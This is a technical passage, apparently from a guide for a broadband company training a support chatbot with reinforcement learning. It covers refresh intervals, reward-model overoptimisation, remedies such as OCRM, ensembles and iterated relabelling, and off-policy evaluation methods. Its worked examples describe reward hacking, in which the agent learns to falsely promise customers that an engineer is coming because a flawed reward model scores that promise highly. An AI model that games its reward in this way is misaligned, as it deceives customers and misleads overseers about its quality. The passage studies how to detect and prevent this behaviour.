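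Pan's runs also give a reason not to copy the constants from Song and colleagues. The runs that used GRPO without any correction, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and a refresh every 64 updates still finished 100 updates with accuracies of 74–78%, even though the product of their learning rate and refresh interval was 50 times the largest stable one in the Llama experiments.

### Checkable answers and learned rewards

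Most of the evidence for long delays comes from tasks in which a program can check the answer.

| Experiment | Task | Source of the reward | Longest delay that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Chat | Learned reward model | Refresh every 10 updates |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Mathematics | Answer check | Refresh every 100 updates |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics with tools | Answer check | 64 updates |
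| Pan | School mathematics | Answer check | Refresh every 96 updates |
| *Stable Asynchrony* | Reasoning | Answer check | 128 updates |
| Ritter and colleagues | Code | Automatic check | About 400 updates |

Song and colleagues also used mathematics problems with checkable answers, as did Li and colleagues. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a reward model, and Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) tested an asynchronous method on both human preferences and mathematics in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. But the delays of 64 updates or more were all tested on tasks with checkable answers.

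This matters for a support chatbot because a learned reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong however unusual the response is. Lambert also says that training on preferences often involves noisier data. That noise would add to the noise from uneven importance weights, so the company may have to refresh its agent more often than these experiments suggest.

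A collapse would also be harder to notice. In mathematics, the reward drops when the model gets worse, but a frozen reward model's score could keep rising as the dialogue agent's responses get worse. However, older responses may resemble the reward model's training data more closely than fresh ones do, so a moderate delay could make the scores more accurate. None of these experiments tests that possibility. They also don't show how staleness affects conversations with people, who can lose patience, because the tasks with several turns involved tools and search engines.

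### Choosing a refresh interval

The company should measure how long generation and training take, then find the shortest interval at which neither has to wait for the other. In the example with 60 and 40 seconds, staying one batch behind is enough. An interval of up to ten updates is a reasonable starting point for chat, given the results from Lanchantin and colleagues. A longer interval makes sense only if it saves enough time to be worthwhile.

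The next step is to test the interval together with the learning rate. Suppose a trial run with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ collapses after 200 updates. If halving the rate only postpones the collapse, it should come after about 400 updates, so the company should continue the run at the halved rate to at least 800 before trusting the setting. It should also compare the results with a short on-policy run, because stale responses can slow learning without causing a collapse. Li and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where early learning was slowest when they allowed delays of up to eight updates.

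Several measurements can show that the interval is too long:

- The effective sample size falls well below its value just after a refresh, and falls further in each cycle.
- The KL divergence between the generating copy and the learner grows from one cycle to the next.
- Accuracy or human ratings of the learner itself fall. The reward in the training log belongs to the generating copy, so it can't show a problem until the next refresh. In Pan's failed runs, accuracy fell after update 80, but the refresh was not due until update 96.
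- Responses suddenly become much shorter or longer.
- Successive updates start to push the parameters in the same direction. Song and colleagues found that near the stability boundary this appears only shortly before a collapse, so it is a poor early warning.

If clipping never affects a response while the KL divergence grows, the company should check which probabilities the code compares, as Pan had to. Otherwise it should go back to an earlier checkpoint, then shorten the interval or lower the learning rate.

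These intervals apply to responses that the agent writes for training. Updates reach live conversations more slowly, because customers can only use a new version once the company releases it. If the company releases one a month and trains for thousands of updates in between, by the end of the month even its newest chats will come from a version thousands of updates behind the one in training. The company needs to handle those chats with methods for recorded data, such as reward-weighted fine-tuning or a Q-function that it retrains after each release.

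## Keeping a frozen reward model reliable as the policy changes

Refreshing the copy of the agent that generates training responses keeps those responses up to date, but a frozen reward model becomes more outdated with every update to the agent. Even a reward model that scores 99% of the agent's responses correctly at the start of training can make the agent much worse.

### How a rare mistake takes over

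Suppose a customer's connection is dead. The reference model gives a good response with probability 0.99, asking about the red light. It gives a bad one with probability 0.01, falsely promising that an engineer is on the way. The true reward is 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one. The frozen reward model scores the good response 1 but the bad one 4, perhaps because customers rated the promise before they found out it was false.

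Under the KL-regularised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the bad response against the good one by $\exp(3/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 20, so odds that start at 1 to 99 rise to about 20 to 99, and the agent makes the false promise 17% of the time. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, and the agent then makes the false promise 80% of the time.

| Policy | Share of false promises | Average score | Average true reward |
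|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 2$ | 4% | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 17% | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 80% | 3.41 | 0.20 |

The true reward falls from the start here because the agent has nothing useful left to learn. In real training, the agent also learns from correct scores, so the true reward usually rises before it falls.

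An ordinary test would probably miss this error. If the company draws pairs of responses from the reference model, only 2% of the pairs contain one response of each kind, so the reward model could still rank almost every pair correctly.

If training scores only recorded responses and none of them is a false promise, the wrong score never enters training. The chance of this is 60% with 50 recorded responses to this situation, but below 1% with 500. If the archive contains false promises at the usual rate, reward-weighted fine-tuning raises their share only to about 4%, because it multiplies each response's frequency by its score. Exponential weights with $\beta = 1$ bring the share back to 17%.

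If the reward model scores only archived responses, nothing measures the new policy's own responses. The training log averages over archived text, so it would look the same whether or not the new policy had started making false promises.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring this effect with people takes a very large number of ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from 90% of the labels. The paper then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

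Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score $R$ followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $a$ were 0.6 and $b$ were 0.1, best-of-$n$ would peak at a KL divergence of 9, which means picking the best of about 22,000 responses.

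Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where high scores no longer go with high quality. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high scores still raises the true reward on average. If the reward and noise have equal variances, it rises half as much as the score.

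#### Training without a separate reward model

DPO on human comparisons can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

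Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted them well. Runs with weak penalties did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but win rates still fell.

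Part of the explanation is that comparisons between pairs of responses don't determine how much probability the policy gives to other responses. Suppose the archive contains two comparisons between a restart and a question about the red light, and each response won once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for these two responses. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the loss is at its minimum when the policy gives each 50%, but also when it gives each 5% and makes a false promise the other 90% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small simulated task that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

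This problem matters to the company even if its frozen reward model ranks the archived pairs perfectly. QRPO reduces the problem by setting a target for each recorded response, but its targets don't determine how the remaining probability is distributed among unrecorded responses.

#### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiments found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

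$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a response in the data is relevant to a new prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 40,000 comparisons to 400,000 raises the logarithm from 6.7 to 9.0 and the limit on the gain by only 16%. Beyond that KL divergence, the comparisons contain no information that could justify moving further.

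Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

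The company can't calculate its KL limit from this formula, because it doesn't know $p$ and because the experiments selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy without training a new one. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit measured for one would be wrong for the other. The theorem also explains only why gains level off, because more optimisation never makes the policy worse with the well-behaved proxy constructed in the proof.

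### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective a developer measures and the true one. The gap has three parts: sampling error, error from the reward model, and error from clipping the KL penalty. For the reward model's part they prove

$$|J_{\text{score}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

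$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. $D_\pi$ and $D_{\text{train}}$ are the probabilities of a history and response under the new policy and in that training data, respectively. $C$ is the square root of the average squared importance weight, and it equals 1 when the two distributions are the same.

In the example with the false promise, if the reference model also wrote the reward model's training data, the score is wrong by 4 on 1% of that data, so $L$ is 0.16 and its square root is 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, $C$ is 1.9 and the bound is 0.75, while the score exaggerates the policy's quality by 0.67. With $\beta = 0.5$, $C$ is 8.0, and the bound and the exaggeration are both 3.2.

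The bound is this tight only because the policy moved towards the one response with a wrong score. A policy that moves just as far towards correctly scored responses has the same $C$ and no error. But training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses. At the regularised optimum, each importance weight is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, so errors among the highest scores matter most, even when the average error on ordinary responses is small. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the reward model's task as an exponentially weighted prediction problem.

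The company can't calculate the whole bound, since $L$ requires the true rewards. It can estimate $C$ if it has the old token probabilities, because $100/C^2$ is the effective sample size of 100 records from the reward model's training distribution. In the example, that sample size is 28 for $\beta = 1$ and less than 2 for $\beta = 0.5$.

Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. If technical faults make up 70% of the rated chats but 30% of all chats, the prompt factor is 1.3 even before the policy changes. Rating more billing chats would reduce this factor, but a stronger KL penalty would not.

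Clipping the KL penalty can understate how far the policy has moved. With $\beta = 0.5$, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 4.4 for the false promise. If the training code caps this number at 2 to reduce noise, the measured KL divergence of that policy falls from 3.2 to 1.3. Scoring more responses reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this underestimate. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how loose the bounds are for a real dialogue agent.

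### Retraining on old comparisons with new weights

Ackermann and colleagues try to reduce the reward model's error without collecting new data. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

They start from an argument about consistency. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the right answer as the data grow. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters that work best on the original agent's responses, and $\theta^*$ those that work best on the current policy's. More comparisons of the original agent's responses bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$. By definition, though,

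$$L_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

where $L_\pi$ is the average loss on the current policy's responses. Unlimited data from the original agent doesn't remove this gap.

Suppose a reward model can only raise or lower its score in proportion to length, and customers like extra detail up to 150 words but lose patience after that. If the original agent writes 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting reward model scores longer replies higher. If training pushes the agent to 300 words, the best-fitting model scores longer replies lower. A reward model that could represent the customers' preferences exactly would not have this problem, because the same parameters would be best for both agents. The argument therefore assumes that the reward model cannot fit human preferences exactly, which is a reasonable assumption for any real one.

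To estimate the loss on the current policy's responses, OCRM multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by an importance weight:

$$L_{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old pairs}}\big[-w\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(h,y_w)-r_\theta(h,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid h)\,\pi(y_l\mid h)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid h)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid h)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one and $\pi_1$ is the original agent. If the current policy is twice as likely as $\pi_1$ to give one response and three times as likely to give the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. The old label stays valid because a person's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them. The company could apply OCRM only to rated chats for which it has $\pi_1$, so it couldn't use chats written by staff.

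Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues used two or three rounds in their main experiments and five in one longer run on summaries. In each round, the policy learned from 100,000 generated responses while the reward model stayed frozen. The researchers then retrained the reward model, made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's optimiser and its value function, the network that predicts rewards.

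An 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled 278,496 pairs for training and judged the final policies. The table shows how often it preferred the policies' answers to the dataset's reference answers. "Standard" means PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it means GRPO.

| Task and policy | Before | DPO | Standard | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
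| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. The other rows each come from one run. The improvement in summaries is large enough to trust, but the 3.4-point improvement in the Qwen chat test could be chance. When GPT-4.1 nano instead provided the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For the smallest model, the extra retraining lengthened the whole process from 549 minutes to 653.

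#### What caused the improvement

The results don't establish that importance weighting caused these gains. Full weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that is about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely under the new policy (a log-ratio of 50) then gets a weight of only 1.05, so the retrained reward model learned from almost the same weighted data as the original.

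They compare this setting with taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. For the longest response in their chat test, which had 106 tokens, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large as this setting.

Changing the KL reference explains much of the improvement. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the optimiser and value function raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference to the latest policy while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds, 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. About two thirds of the full method's gain over PPO after three rounds was therefore achieved without changing the reward model.

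The remaining four points may come from the weights, from chance or from training a new reward model. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes, so replacing one with the other may stop the policy from exploiting the first one's mistakes. The experiments didn't include a reward model retrained without weights, which would have separated these explanations. Less flattening didn't clearly help, either. In two-round tests, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

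The theory has better support from a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. Having so few dimensions made it possible to use the full weights. Standard PPO stagnated, while OCRM came close to the best policy in three rounds.

If the company wants to try OCRM, it should also run the missing comparison, using a new KL reference with each of three reward models: the old one, one retrained without weights, and one retrained with weights. It should run each setup several times.

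### Other remedies

#### A stronger KL penalty

In the example, a $\beta$ of 4.3 would limit false promises to 2%. But the penalty restricts good changes as well as bad ones. With this $\beta$, a response that really was one point better than another would gain only 26% in relative odds, so the agent would learn little from correct scores.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably raise the gold score, though they warn that this result could depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning $\beta$ improved PPO, but it still performed worse than OCRM.

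Moving the reference to the latest policy, as OCRM does, loosens the penalty. Each stage stays close to the previous one, but nothing limits the total distance from the reward model's training data. The company should move the reference only after people have confirmed that the latest policy is better than the previous one.

#### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, then uses their average or their lowest score. Suppose three models all give the good response 1, and give the false promise 4, 0 and −1. The average for the false promise is 1, so training leaves its share at 1%. If training uses the lowest score instead, with $\beta = 1$, the share drops to about 0.1%. If all three models give the false promise 4, the ensemble changes nothing. The models are likely to share this error when they learn from the same ratings by customers who hadn't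 yet noticed that no engineer was coming.

Ackermann and colleagues cite three papers in which ensembles improved the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of the three, state in its title that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Taking the ensemble's lowest score can also penalize a good response just because it is unfamiliar. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret instead, comparing the policy under each plausible reward with the best policy for that reward.

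#### Reward-on-the-Line

In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use several Q-networks to adjust rewards when the topic changes. They train the networks on one topic, such as negotiations over phones, and measure how often two networks choose the same response on that topic and on others, which requires no labels. They then fit a line, with slope $k$ and intercept $b$, that predicts agreement on the other topics from agreement on the first. They multiply every training reward by $k$, add $b$ to the last reward of each conversation, and train again.

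The evaluation compared Reward-on-the-Line with four other methods on US Supreme Court hearings and Craigslist negotiations. The main test measured how closely the agent's top-ranked candidate response matched a reference response. Reward-on-the-Line scored 0.75 on the hearings and 0.72 on the negotiations, while the best alternatives scored 0.73 and 0.70. In the negotiations, a language model that compared responses for relevance to the goal preferred PPO's.

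The adjustment itself seems unlikely to help. The method doesn't discount later rewards, so the adjustment changes every return from $G$ to $kG + b$. If $k$ is positive, the best response stays the same. In the example, the false promise would still score higher than the question about the red light. With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by $k$ is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. The small gains may come from a better scale for training the network, or from chance.

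The method also addresses a shift between topics, while the broadband company is mainly concerned about its policy moving away from the reward model's training data. Agreement is still a useful measurement, because the company can check it on the new agent's responses without asking anyone to rate them.

#### New labels for the newest responses

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the current policy's responses. Meta did this in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting new comparisons in weekly batches and updating the reward models as the chat models changed. It still does something similar for its AI characters, for which Nie and colleagues retrained the reward models after each release.

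Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and a fresh reward model makes each round behave like the first, the total gold score is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Using two rounds instead of one raises the score by $0.69\,bd$, and using four raises it by $1.39\,bd$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances can be summed.

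*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter agent. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and a new, much smaller reward model learned from the labels. Gold scores rose over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so the policy could exploit the reward models' errors more freely than usual.

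Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of managing the data, including training on the latest comparisons alone. Restarting the policy from the original imitation-trained model in each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, because training with a new reward model doesn't automatically remove behaviours learned from the old one.

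If the company adds 1,000 new comparisons to 40,000 old ones, the new ones will make up only 2.4% of the training data. The company should give them extra weight and test the new reward model on a separate set of the latest policy's responses.

Some methods don't freeze the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that uses the policy's internal activations and keeps adapting to them during training. The policy then has no fixed set of errors to exploit, but training would lose the fixed target and reusable scores that make freezing attractive.

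### Warning signs and when to stop

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends considering human judgements on held-out examples, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration, in addition to the reward model's score.

If the company trained the reward model on comparisons, it can check calibration cheaply. At each checkpoint, the new and previous versions of the agent answer the same recorded histories, and people choose between the answers. Where the new answer scores one point higher, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time in 300 such pairs, the score exaggerates the improvement, because the 18-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about six points.

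The company should also repeat the test it ran before freezing the reward model, in which people choose between two of the agent's own answers. If the reward model matched 75% of their choices then and matches 65% now, the drop is larger than the margin of error, which is about seven points when each test uses 300 pairs.

Other measurements need no new labels, so the company can take them more often:

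- The agent uses one phrase or style more and more. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, which a support agent could easily learn to overuse.
- Answers keep getting longer. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.
- Reward models trained on different parts of the ratings agree less on the new agent's responses than on the old ones. Steady agreement doesn't rule out an error they share.
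- The effective sample size of the reward model's training data falls, which means the policy is moving away from the responses that people rated.

These indicate when to pay for human judgements ahead of schedule, but they don't show that quality has dropped, since a better agent also writes differently. The company needs human judgements even if it scores only archived responses. It should also save several checkpoints from the first pass through the data, because the DPO runs peaked so early.

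If the score rises but people no longer prefer the new version, the company should stop training and go back to the last version people preferred. If the reward model still ranks that version's answers accurately, training again from there with a higher $\beta$ may be enough.

Unfreezing the reward model is worthwhile when it ranks the agent's current answers inaccurately and people still see clear room for improvement in them. The company should then collect comparisons of the latest answers, concentrating on the topics where the reward model did worst, and add them to the old comparisons. After retraining and testing the reward model, the company should freeze it again, rescore the archive and restart the agent from the original reference model.

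## Testing the policy before and after release

Even if people prefer the new agent's answers when it is tested on recorded conversation histories, the broadband company still doesn't know how whole conversations with customers will turn out. The company could find out by releasing the agent, but that would expose customers to the agent's faults. Off-policy evaluation uses conversations generated with another policy to estimate the outcome before release.

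### Estimating results from old chats

The estimate uses importance weights, this time to measure a policy instead of updating it. For $n$ recorded conversations with returns $G_i$ and whole-conversation weights $w_i$, the ordinary and normalised estimates of the new policy's expected return are

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

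Suppose 1,000 recorded chats begin with a dead connection. The old chatbot asked about the red light 1% of the time, the new agent asks 90% of the time, and the two behave identically afterwards. A chat that includes the question has a weight of 90, and any other chat has a weight of about 0.1. If asking the question solves 80% of cases and other responses solve 50%, the new agent's true success rate is 77%. The table shows the estimates when the archive happens to contain ten, five or no chats with the question.

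| Chats with the question | Average weight | Ordinary estimate | Normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 77% | 77% | 12 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 41% | 75% | 7 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 5% | 50% | 1,000 |

Normalising helps in the second row, where the ordinary estimate is far too low only because the weights add up to too little. In the last row, the normalised estimate is just the old chatbot's success rate, and only the average weight of 0.10 reveals the problem. Even in the first row, an effective sample size of 12 chats leaves a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

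The estimate becomes less reliable as the policy being tested diverges from the recorded one, because fewer chats carry most of the weight. The ordinary estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high, while the normalised estimate may depend on how a single chat ended. This is awkward for the company, which has the most to learn about an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one.

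Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested estimators on agents that shopped on a simulated website, answered questions, and carried out science and household tasks in text. The ratios between the two policies' probabilities for a whole run spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In most comparisons, the researchers made five versions of an agent by replacing different shares of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, then checked whether each estimator ranked the versions correctly. Ordinary importance sampling had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true results. The normalised form averaged 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its successes to ties caused by numerical rounding.

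Their own method learns to simulate the environment from recorded runs, then runs the new agent in the simulation. The method averaged 0.82, but the uncertainty is large because most comparisons used only five versions (one 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00). A customer is also probably harder to simulate than a web page.

### ENIGMA

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, developed an estimator for dialogue called ENIGMA. It needs neither the old policy's probabilities nor a simulated user. Instead of multiplying ratios turn by turn, it learns one ratio directly:

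$$\zeta(h,y) = \frac{\text{how often the new policy would reach } h \text{ and respond } y}{\text{how often this happens in the records}}$$

If $\zeta$ is right, the weighted records look like the new agent's own conversations. ENIGMA uses a condition that such conversations must satisfy. It pads each conversation to a fixed length with dummy turns and follows the last one with the start of another conversation, so the process never ends. In the long run, the average of any quantity $\nu$ must then be the same at one turn as at the next:

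$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[\zeta(h,y)\,\big(\nu(h',y') - \nu(h,y)\big)\big] = 0$$

Here $h'$ is the next recorded history, and $y'$ is the new agent's response to it. Training adjusts $\nu$ to make any violation of this condition as large as possible, and adjusts $\zeta$ to remove it. The final estimate is the sum of $\zeta$ times the reward, divided by the sum of $\zeta$. Without this normalisation, the estimates did not approach the true values.

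In the flight-booking test of ENIGMA, 20 people each talked five times with each of 24 agents and scored the conversations. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's score from the conversations of the other 23. A second test used 29 chit-chat agents that people had rated on ten qualities. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the human scores, averaged over the types of score. In the comparison method, the agent talks to a simulated customer or, for chit-chat, to a copy of itself.

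| Test | ENIGMA | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, all agents | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Flight booking, better agents only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Chit-chat, all records | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chit-chat, a tenth of the records | 0.73 | – |
| Chit-chat, without records from similar agents | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The last row is closest to evaluating a truly new agent. Jiang and colleagues cite a lower bound on the mean squared error of off-policy estimates. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the two policies, so a better algorithm can't make up for missing coverage. They therefore collected conversations from agents similar to the ones under test. The original flight-booking dataset contained only conversations between people, who almost always booked the right ticket, so it held little evidence about how agents fail. The broadband company would face the same problem if it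 estimated a chatbot's results from staff chats.

These agents had also all learned by imitation, and training against a reward model may take an agent further from the records than imitation does. Correlation measures only whether the estimates rise and fall with the true scores, so estimates that were all 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly.

### Correcting a judge with old ratings

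The company could also let a model score the new agent's responses and use human ratings of old responses to correct its errors. If $\hat g$ is the judge's score and $g$ the human rating, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\text{new}_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g_i - \hat g(\text{old}_i)\big)$$

where the weights add up to one. If the judge gives the new agent an average of 0.80 but overrates comparable old responses by 0.10, the corrected estimate is 0.70. Statisticians call such estimates doubly robust because they work if either the judge or the weights are accurate.

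*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) bases the weights on similarity of meaning. It converts every prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matches new responses to nearby old ones. Apart from some smoothing, an old response's weight is the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other old response. This works even without either model's probabilities.

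One test used human preferences about other models' responses in Chatbot Arena, a public collection of comparisons, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to a pool of opponents. A large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off from the true win rates by 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and 23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A majority vote of small models, corrected with equal weights, was off by 12 and 11 points. With the similarity weights, the errors fell to 3 points and 1 point.

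The GPT-4 result depended on the embedding. Using weighted word counts instead raised the error from 3 points to 11. The method also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. "An engineer is on the way" means the same thing whether or not anyone has booked an engineer, so the company couldn't count on this correction to catch false promises. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

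If the company uses its frozen reward model as the judge, it must correct the scores with ratings that it kept out of training, because the reward model's errors on its own training data would understate its errors on new data.

### Evaluating a few decisions

Importance weights are much easier to handle when the company evaluates a choice among a few options instead of the choice of every word. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach that analyses data from people's wearable devices. They evaluated only two choices, which were when to use a tool, such as web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

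They also corrected for missing ratings by predicting how likely a user was to rate each turn. If users rate one kind of turn 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, a rating of the first kind of turn counts four times as much as a rating of the second. This corrects only for differences the prediction captures.

A policy that always used a tool had the highest overall score, 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one, but it did much worse with users who had low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Its overall lead also depended on weighting the parts of the score by health literacy, since it scored lower than never using a tool on both satisfaction and an objective measure. The study had seven students divided among four groups, so it is better evidence for checking subgroups than for any particular policy. It also evaluated each turn separately, so it doesn't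 show how a decision would change the rest of a conversation.

### The Montreal chatbot

Serban and colleagues trained several versions of their 2017 chatbot, estimated each version's score from recorded conversations and then tested them on the public. The chatbot competed in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for agents that chat about popular topics through a smart speaker. At the end of a conversation, users could give a score from 1 to 5.

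The chatbot's 22 response models, which included templates, search engines and neural networks, proposed candidate responses to each message. Some candidates took priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?" When no candidate had priority, a policy scored them all using 1,458 features of the response and the conversation, then chose one. The researchers first trained this policy on nearly 200,000 crowdsourced ratings of single responses.

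#### The reward model and the training

Ratings of single responses don't show what makes people enjoy a whole conversation, so the researchers also trained a reward model to predict, at every turn, the user's final score for the dialogue. It averaged five linear regressions, each with 23 features such as the response's length and the sentiment of the user's last message. The researchers used 4,340 rated dialogues and held back a quarter for testing.

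The reward model explained very little of the variation in users' scores. Its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average score, and its rank correlation with users' scores was 0.19. The dataset was small, and a user's score also depended on speech-recognition errors, mood and expectations. The researchers excluded unrated conversations, although they thought users who left without rating were more likely to be dissatisfied.

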